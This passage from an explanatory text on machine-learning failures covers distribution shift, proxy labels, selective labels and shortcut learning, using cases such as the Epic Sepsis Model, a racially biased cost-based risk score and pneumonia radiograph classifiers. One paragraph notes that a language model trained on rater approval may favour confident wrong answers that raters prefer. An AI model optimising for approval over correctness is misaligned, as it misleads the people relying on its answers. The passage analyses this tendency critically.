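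Unlabelled data cannot reveal λ. Suppose the post office's customers all swap the meanings of the digits 1 and 7, and the machine reads only those two digits. The images would look the same as before, so D would be zero. But any rule that was right before the swap would now be wrong, and every rule's error rates before and after the swap would add up to 100%. λ is therefore 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as a term that people usually can't estimate without some labelled examples from the new domain. If λ is large, no single rule does well in both domains, so training on the old data alone is unlikely to produce a rule that works in the new one.

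Trying to reduce D can make λ larger. Some methods train a network to turn images into an internal description from which a classifier can't tell labelled images from new ones. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* points out that this also implicitly changes λ. Suppose half of the labelled photographs show tanks, but only a tenth of the new ones do. If the description kept tanks recognisable, the classifier could use them to guess which collection a photograph came from. To make the collections indistinguishable, the network has to make tanks harder to tell from trees.

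No method avoids this problem without an assumption that links P to Q. The labels could follow shape in one possible world and location in another. Both worlds have the same labelled pictures from the original recipe and the same unlabelled pictures with randomised positions, so any learning method that uses only those pictures must produce the same model in both. The correct answers in the two worlds are opposite for half of the randomised pictures. The model's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 50%, and in at least one world it gets at least a quarter of the randomised pictures wrong. People dismiss the second world because they know what "star" means, which they did not learn from these pictures. Covariate shift with enough overlap, label shift with known error rates and a small λ are all assumptions that link P to Q, and each needs support from outside the training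 collection.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The alternative is to collect labels under the new conditions, where Hoeffding's margin applies as well as it did under the old ones. Medical researchers have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record systems hold about 41% of the US inpatient market, developed version 1 on data from three health care organisations and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries from a patient's record and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8.

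Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three outside evaluations with 922,754 patients at 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The evidence is less independent than the number of patients suggests, because two of the evaluations took place at the University of Michigan over overlapping periods, so some patients were probably counted twice, and the third supplied the other nine sites.

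Some of the drop from Epic's figures may also reflect different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, Epic's definition relied on the treatment patients received, while the first Michigan evaluation used criteria from two federal health agencies.

The AUCs indicate that the sites differed by more than label shift, since a change in the sepsis rate alone would leave the AUC unchanged. In the nine-hospital network, the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while two with rates below 5% reached 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. A plausible reason is that very sick patients without sepsis resemble patients with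 it, so P(x | y) also differs between hospitals.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits in Houston by mostly Hispanic and Black patients. The researchers thought this population was very different from the one used to develop the model. When they counted only sepsis within six hours of an alert, version 1 of the model caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

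### Scores from before the doctors acted

An alert is most useful while nobody suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how well version 1 performed at that point, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off, and tried three cut-offs. The last was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which might mean that staff were treating sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.

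| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model is the same in every row. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of these before the patient met the formal criteria, so even the usual evaluation, in the middle row, counts many scores that came too late to give a doctor new information. Records made after an order contain evidence that doctors suspected sepsis, much as the scans in the pneumonia study contained evidence of which hospital they came from. A useful alert has to work without that evidence. The inputs available before an order have a different distribution from those over a whole stay, even though they come from the same patients in the same hospital.

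Any model would have performed somewhat worse early in a stay, because less information is available then. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from doctors. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. So dependence on doctors' actions probably explains part of the decline, but not most of it. The method may also have contributed to the Epic model's result below 0.5, since patients without sepsis often stayed for days and had more chances to reach a high score than patients whom doctors began treating within hours.

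An Epic spokesperson replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Alerts could improve outcomes, because they may speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of only one study that showed a possible improvement. That study found 44% lower odds of death after a hospital introduced alerts, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the group treated after the alerts began.

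### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients, so it uses data from the new distribution instead of an assumption about it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

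| Health system | Sepsis rate after exclusions | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Precision at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 had a higher AUC at every site. Version 2 also held up better when Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the doctors' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, with an AUC still between 0.80 and 0.90.

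Most alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the best AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because a smaller share of its patients had sepsis. At Oregon's sepsis rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct instead of a fifth. But sepsis rates can't explain the differences in AUC. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections that patients already have when they arrive, which appear early, than infections that begin in hospital. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied widely. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold. These figures leave out people who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises ignoring such patients' early scores. At Michigan, they made up 30% of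 all sepsis cases.

Because every site had tuned the model, the study can't show how well it works at a new site without tuning. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%, close to the tuned results, when they used the highest score in each stay, with an eight-hour window before onset for patients who developed sepsis. Its AUC fell to 0.62 and its precision to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, when they tested each hourly prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a twelve-hour horizon, and got AUCs from 0.75 to 0.85. Tuning may explain the difference, but so may the way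 Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC. They averaged AUCs computed separately for each hour of the stay, which gives the model no credit for scores that are higher in the first hours, when most sepsis occurs.

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 locally at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and tested it on 198,494 encounters. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training. When they counted only predictions from before clinical recognition, the AUC held steady before the first blood culture and the first intravenous antibiotics but dropped to 0.75 before the first lactate order. They write that performance did not fall significantly, but these results are less clear. The lower figure matters because lactate was the earliest sign of treatment in nearly half of the stays in the Michigan data. It is still far better than version 1's 0.47, although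 the hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differ.

### Predictions that change the data

Dutta and colleagues hid the model's scores from doctors. Staff at Wong and colleagues' four sites saw its alerts, which may have changed the data used to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient's organs were deteriorating and someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition may count as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in sepsis rates after version 2 was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

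Acting on a model's predictions can also lower its measured precision. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged patients would develop sepsis, and the alerts lead doctors to give early antibiotics that prevent half of those cases. The model's precision then falls from 20% to 10%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a general account of such feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The distribution in use now depends on the model itself, so write it as Q_f. The error that matters is

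E_{Q_f}[ loss(f(X), Y) ],

in which f appears twice, once in the predictions and once in the world they produce. Builders often respond to a shift by retraining on recent data, which changes the distribution again. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles down if the distribution reacts weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably smooth and curved. It settles on a model that is the best fit to the data it brings about. Another model, which would bring about different data, might still have a lower error.

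Predictions can have a low error and still do no good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients without losing its ability to rank them by risk. Suppose a hospital gives a demanding treatment to 200 patients, half of whom have some marker in their blood. Of the 100 with the marker, 40 die, and of the 100 without it, 20 die. A model that predicts death from the marker has an AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, of 0.62. The hospital then stops giving the treatment to patients with the marker because it seems unlikely to save them. Of the next 100 patients with the marker, 80 die, while the death rate among those without it stays the same, and the AUC rises to 0.80.

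A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual death rates, would catch the change, since the model predicted a 40% death rate for these patients and 80% died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nothing, and so has been no use for deciding on treatment. But a hospital that sees poor calibration may retrain the model. The new model would predict 80%, doctors would continue to withhold the treatment, and the next year's deaths would match the prediction. Importance weighting could not recover the old survival rate from the new records, because they contain no treated patients with the marker. To find out what the treatment does for such patients, the hospital would have to treat some of them again, preferably chosen at random.

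## When the recorded label is not the thing wanted

The hospital that withheld treatment had accurate records of deaths but could not use them to answer its question about the treatment. Even when the records are correct and conditions have not changed since training, a model can predict the recorded label perfectly and still do the wrong task.

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that builders use in place of the one they want. Suppose again that an Army log supplies the labels for the tank photographs, and that the clerk makes random slips on one photograph in ten. The best way to predict this log is still to recognise tanks, because "tank" remains the more probable entry for any photograph that contains one. A network that does so scores about 90% on held-out photographs and is right about tanks every time. Now suppose that another clerk makes no random slips but always records "no tank"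 when a tank is under camouflage netting, as a fifth of them are. A network can predict this log perfectly by answering "no tank" whenever it detects netting. It then gets a higher held-out score than the first network, even though it misses a fifth of the tanks.

When the label is a quantity, the effect of the mismatch can be written down. Let Y be the recorded quantity and Y* the wanted one, and let m(x) and m*(x) be their averages among cases with input x. With squared loss, a flexible model and enough examples, training approaches m. The error that m makes about Y* is

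E[ (m(X) − Y*)² ] = E[ (m*(X) − Y*)² ] + E[ (m(X) − m*(X))² ].

The first term on the right is the error that even the best predictor of Y* would make. The second term measures the gap between the label and the target, and does not depend on the number of training examples. If the recording errors are random and cancel out, m equals m* and more data helps. If they are systematic, more labels of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of m, which differs from m*.

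### Health cost in place of health need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and often use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm. They had access to its inputs, its training label and the patients' later records, which outsiders rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict how much a patient's care will cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

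The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and across the range of scores they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

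Both findings can be true because Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, but insurance doesn't provide transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to lower trust in the health care system and to the way some doctors perceive Black patients. Given that difference in costs, an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill Black patients are.

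To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the patients' actual health, which is not available when an algorithm makes its predictions. To see what a real model could do, they trained three models on two-thirds of the data that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the held-out patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

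| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the margins were modest, and the total-cost model captured slightly more of the avoidable costs than the chronic-condition model did. The choice of label mattered more than those columns show, because the share of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubled between the first row and the last.

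The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients from its national data and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, reduced that excess to 7,758, a cut of 84%. A large cut is unsurprising because the new label includes health, which is also what the comparison measures. It also doesn't show that the newly selected patients would benefit more from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding those who would benefit most is a causal question, which health systems avoid by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most.

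Giving a model more inputs can make a proxy label more harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should use all the data they have, because an uninformative input will do no harm. But an input can be informative about the label and misleading about the target. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but they have records only of who is arrested again. Suppose that 40% of people with earlier convictions reoffend and 20% of people without them, in two equally large neighbourhoods with the same mix of people. Police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a fifth of them in the other. The rearrest rates are then:

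| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | 20% | 8% |
| No earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

A model given only people's convictions predicts rearrest rates of 14% for those with convictions and 7% for those without, which correctly ranks them by their risk of reoffending. Adding the neighbourhood makes its predictions of arrest more accurate. But it now ranks people without convictions in the heavily policed neighbourhood above people with convictions in the other neighbourhood, even though the people with convictions are twice as likely to reoffend.

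Language models learn from proxy labels too. In the first stage of training, the label is the next word in a human-written text. If most texts on a subject repeat the same mistake, the best prediction repeats it. Developers then usually ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Approval is closer to what the developers want, but a rater who can't check a proof may prefer a confident wrong one to a hesitant right one. Predicting that rater's choices better would not make the proofs more correct.

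### Deaths that treatment prevented

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would predict each patient's chance of dying, and the hospital would admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which produced readable rules, had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

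*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia but thought the lower death rate among patients with asthma was probably real. Their explanation, based on their knowledge of hospital practice, was that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and none of its 46 inputs records whether a patient went to intensive care.

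The records can be used to estimate

P( death | x, with the care such patients usually received ).

To decide whom to send home, the hospital needed to know

P( death if treated at home | x ),

and, strictly speaking, how much admission would reduce it. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die in intensive care but 20% would die at home, while the figures for other patients are 11% with the usual care and 12% at home. A model trained on the records ranks the patients with asthma as the safest, so the hospital sends home the people who gain most from being admitted. The held-out patients received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma rule improves the test score. The error would appear only after the hospital had acted on it, when the death rate among these patients rose from 5% to 20%. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* calls this kind of prediction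 a self-defeating prophecy.

Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, described the model as good for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. The recorded label is the right one for an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care.

The project team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing that input, but rejected the neural networks because they might contain similar patterns that the team couldn't see. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead, because anyone could read and change its weight for asthma.

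Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate model that was still readable, because it adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. Its AUC on the reanalysed dataset was 0.857. It again associated asthma with lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason.

Reading the model helps only when a pattern looks wrong to someone. If treatment had halved the extra risk from asthma instead of reversing it, the model would have shown asthma as a moderate risk, and probably nobody would have objected. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would measure the right outcome, but Caruana and colleagues note that such trials are usually unethical. The first Epic Sepsis Model used a definition of sepsis based on treatment, which similarly mixed illness with doctors' decisions.

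### Outcomes recorded only for some people

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the test that would settle the diagnosis (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

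D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. Where the model was stricter than the loan officers, he could check it against repayment records. Where it would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan and so no record. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants:

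| Officers | Model | Applicants | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 500 | 25 | 475 |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Refuse | Approve | 100 | unknown | unknown |
| Refuse | Refuse | 300 | unknown | unknown |

The officers approved 600 people, of whom 10% defaulted. The model would also approve 600 people, including 500 whom the officers approved and 100 whom they refused. Only 5% of the 500 defaulted, but this doesn't show that the model would halve the default rate, because no one knows how many of the other 100 would default. The rate among all 600 could be anywhere from 4.2% to 20.8%. The model would produce fewer defaults than the officers only if fewer than 35 of those 100 people defaulted.

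With ten times as many applicants, every number in the table would be ten times larger and the range of possible default rates would stay the same. A held-out set taken from past loans doesn't help either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that such a set measures

E[ (Y − f(X))² | the person was accepted ],

which can differ greatly from the error over all applicants.

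The bank could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would repay as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details, which importance weighting also assumes. This is reasonable if officers decided from the application form alone and approved some applicants of every kind. But an officer may have refused someone because of an interview answer that wasn't recorded on the form. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the same difficulty with judges, who may know things about a defendant that the algorithm doesn't. Without an assumption about that missing information, the paper can give only partial answers about how an algorithm would compare with the judges. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all methods of filling in missing outcomes depend on assumptions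 that nobody can verify.

Retraining a model only on the people it accepted can make it more extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the model accepts only people with a certain trait, and all of them turn out well. The new training data then contain only successes, all from people with the trait. The model that best fits these data gives the trait the largest weight allowed, regardless of how the rejected people would have turned out.

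Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that uses differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70, and their cases are alike. The model chooses 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, and researchers compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70, since they know the outcomes for both groups. This shows how well the model selects people for detention, but not what would happen if it released people whom even the lenient judge detained.

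A randomised trial can measure the effect of giving human decision-makers a model's advice, even though refused applicants have no outcomes. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose officers without the model review 1,000 random applicants and approve 540 who repay and 60 who default. Officers with the model's advice review another 1,000 and approve 570 who repay and 50 who default. The number of good borrowers, G, who would repay a loan is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The officers refused G − 540 good borrowers without the model and G − 570 with it. G cancels when we subtract, so the advice prevented about 30 refusals of good borrowers and about 10 defaults. The trial would give only a range for the effect of letting the model decide alone, because the model could approve applicants whom no officer had approved.

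### The dispute over predictive decisions

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that problems like these undermine predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. From 387 articles, reports and web pages, they picked eight such systems, including COMPAS, which US courts use to predict reoffending, and assessed each against seven objections. Among these are that the target variable differs from what the developers care about, that the people in the training data differ from those the system will judge, and that a good prediction needn't lead to a good decision. For example, a model may correctly predict that a student will leave school, but extra tutoring won't prevent it if the family is moving to another city.

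Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every system, though they marked it as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations. They conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. At present, they write, critics have to prove the harm of one system after another. (They also retell the asthma case as one about readmission to hospital, but the predicted outcome was death.)

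Predictions do have advantages over human judgement and bureaucratic rules. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy and often biased, and that officials seldom test whether the rules meet their goals. Both also rely on proxies, such as income for need. Four years earlier, Obermeyer and colleagues were more hopeful about proxies. They concluded that "label biases are fixable", because changing the label had removed most of the disparity they measured.

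Their work suggests that a proxy label can be defended even if it differs from the target. If cost understated every patient's need by the same amount, ranking patients by cost would still select the neediest. The harm arose because the gap between cost and need differed between the patients being compared. The researchers could measure that difference because the hospital's records also contained diagnoses and test results. A developer who measures the gap in this way and shows that it is too small to change many decisions has a reasonable case for using the proxy.

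Wang and colleagues object that some mismatch between the label and the thing wanted always remains, and that it matters more in decisions about individuals than in the averages that social scientists usually study. Even the count of chronic conditions is still a proxy for need, though a better one. But they would allow a system whose developer answered their objections, so the disagreement is largely about how often developers can. A health system can compare costs with medical records it already holds. A court that wants to compare arrests with crimes would need evidence of offending that doesn't depend on the police, and it still couldn't observe what the people it kept in jail would have done if released.

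## Shortcuts: rules that hold in the data but not in the task

The network that told stars from moons by location was trained on correctly labeled pictures, so better labels would not have helped. In those pictures, position was related to class in a way the builders didn't want the network to rely on. Location was a shortcut because the network did well on held-out pictures by using it, then failed when position no longer matched class. Every shortcut depends on an incidental relation that holds in the collected data but may not hold in all the cases where the builders want to use the model.

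Dermatologists may draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, so in a clinic's photo archive, ink may be more common beside melanomas than beside harmless moles. A network trained on the archive could learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. It would do well on held-out photographs from the archive, but it would flag far too many harmless moles at a clinic that marks every mole before photographing it.

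Like the location rule, the ink rule would not be a case of overfitting, because more photographs from the same clinic would only confirm it.

Labels that record the wrong thing are a different problem. Suppose the archive recorded which moles a doctor decided to remove, not which ones were cancerous. A network could predict those decisions perfectly from the moles themselves and still miss the cancers that doctors overlooked. The clinic could find out which problem it has by drawing ink beside randomly chosen moles and labeling the new photographs the same way as the old ones. A network that relies on the ink would then get many of the recorded labels wrong, while one that predicts doctors' decisions from the moles would score as well as before.

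Relying on context can be reasonable. A patient's age is not part of the mole, but melanoma is more common in older people in most places, so a rule that uses age should keep working at most clinics. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that people use context too, reacting faster to an object in its usual setting, but that they lose much less accuracy than networks do when that setting is missing. Networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass is a useful clue that an image shows a cow, but a rule that depends on grass fails in places where most model builders would want it to work.

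### When the best score requires the shortcut

Suppose 1,000 moles in the archive look equally worrying, and 200 of them are melanomas. Staff have drawn ink beside some of them:

| | Melanoma | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 120 | 80 |
| No ink | 80 | 720 |

A rule that ignores the ink can do no better than call all 1,000 moles harmless, which is wrong for the 200 melanomas. A rule that calls only the inked moles melanomas is wrong 160 times. At a clinic that marks every mole, the ink rule would call all 1,000 moles melanomas and be wrong about the 800 harmless ones. If people photographed similar moles at home without ink, a network that reports probabilities would put the risk of melanoma at 10%, when it is 20%.

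The same conflict arises whenever an incidental feature adds information about the label. Let Y be 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a harmless mole, let S be what the photograph shows of the mole, and let Z be the ink. The best prediction from the mole alone is p(S) = P(Y = 1 | S), and the best prediction from both is p(S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S, Z). With squared loss,

E[ (Y − p(S))² ] = E[ (Y − p(S, Z))² ] + E[ (p(S, Z) − p(S))² ].

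For the moles in the table, the three terms are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.04. The last term is positive whenever the ink carries information about the label that the mole itself doesn't show. Any predictor that ignores the ink then has a higher expected loss on the archive than the best predictor that uses it. (If the builders count mistakes instead, the ink matters only where it changes the more probable answer, as it does here.)

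So builders who choose models by held-out score will prefer one that makes good use of the ink, provided the test set is large enough to reveal the difference. Adding photographs from the archive or using a better network makes this more likely. To avoid choosing such a model, builders have to accept a lower score or change the data so that ink no longer predicts cancer. They faced no such choice with the star-and-moon pictures, because a model could get a perfect score from shape alone.

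### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals shows this conflict in real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three US hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and Indiana University's network 3,807. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs, but in only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

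The researchers trained the same kind of convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They assigned all of a patient's images to the same split and tested only on held-out patients. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
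| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

At each hospital separately, the joint model was about as good as a model trained only on that hospital's data, even though its 0.931 looks like a large improvement. Recognising the hospital helps a great deal in ranking a patient from Mount Sinai against one from the NIH, but it can't help rank two patients from the same hospital.

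Zech and colleagues tested how well the hospital alone predicted pneumonia by ignoring the images and ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which gave an AUC of 0.861. About 91.5% of radiographs with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of those without it did. With ties counted as half, these rates give a similar AUC of (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2, or about 0.857.

A network can easily learn which hospital an image comes from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly classified 99.95% of held-out images from NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each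 enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Differences in equipment, processing or file compression may have left traces across the whole image.

None of this proves that the joint model used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on the two hospitals together, although it could not have learned that the NIH's pneumonia rate was lower. Perhaps it responded to signs of severe illness, or to the look of X-rays taken on portable machines, which Mount Sinai used for most of its images because many patients were too unstable to move.

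To test the cause directly, Zech and colleagues built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In every collection, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, and trained a new network on each collection.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
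|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The two hospitals, their machines and the training method were the same in every row, so the images held the same clues to which hospital they came from. In the middle row those clues carried no information about pneumonia, and the network did about as well at Indiana as on its own held-out patients. As the hospitals' pneumonia rates moved apart, the held-out score rose, whichever hospital had more cases. A difference in image quality or severity of illness at one hospital could hardly explain why the score rose in both cases. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.71 when the rates are 9% and 1%, and about 0.76 when they are 9.9% and 0.1%.

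The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse at Indiana is weaker. Only 39 of the Indiana radiographs showed pneumonia, so the uncertainty intervals are wide, and all five overlap. The two most unequal collections also took almost all of their pneumonia cases from one hospital, and a network that has seen less varied cases might do worse elsewhere even if it uses no shortcut. In the first experiment, the joint model's 0.931 was a misleading estimate of how it would do at Indiana, but it still had the highest AUC of the three models there, so training on both hospitals may have helped.

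Zech and colleagues compared held-out and outside performance five times, and in two of those comparisons the drop was not statistically significant. In both, a model trained on a single hospital was tested at Indiana, and the AUCs fell by 0.025 and 0.046. With 39 cases at Indiana, a real drop of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The labels may also have contributed to the differences between hospitals. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted a case even when the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which helps to explain the hospital's pneumonia rate of 34.2%.

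A model trained and used at a single hospital may still learn a shortcut. A network could tell images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the inpatient group and 32.8% in the emergency group, so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues later found, only by looking through the images by hand, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

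### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease in chest radiographs and reported very high accuracy. They often took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so nearly any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and then tested them on images from elsewhere.

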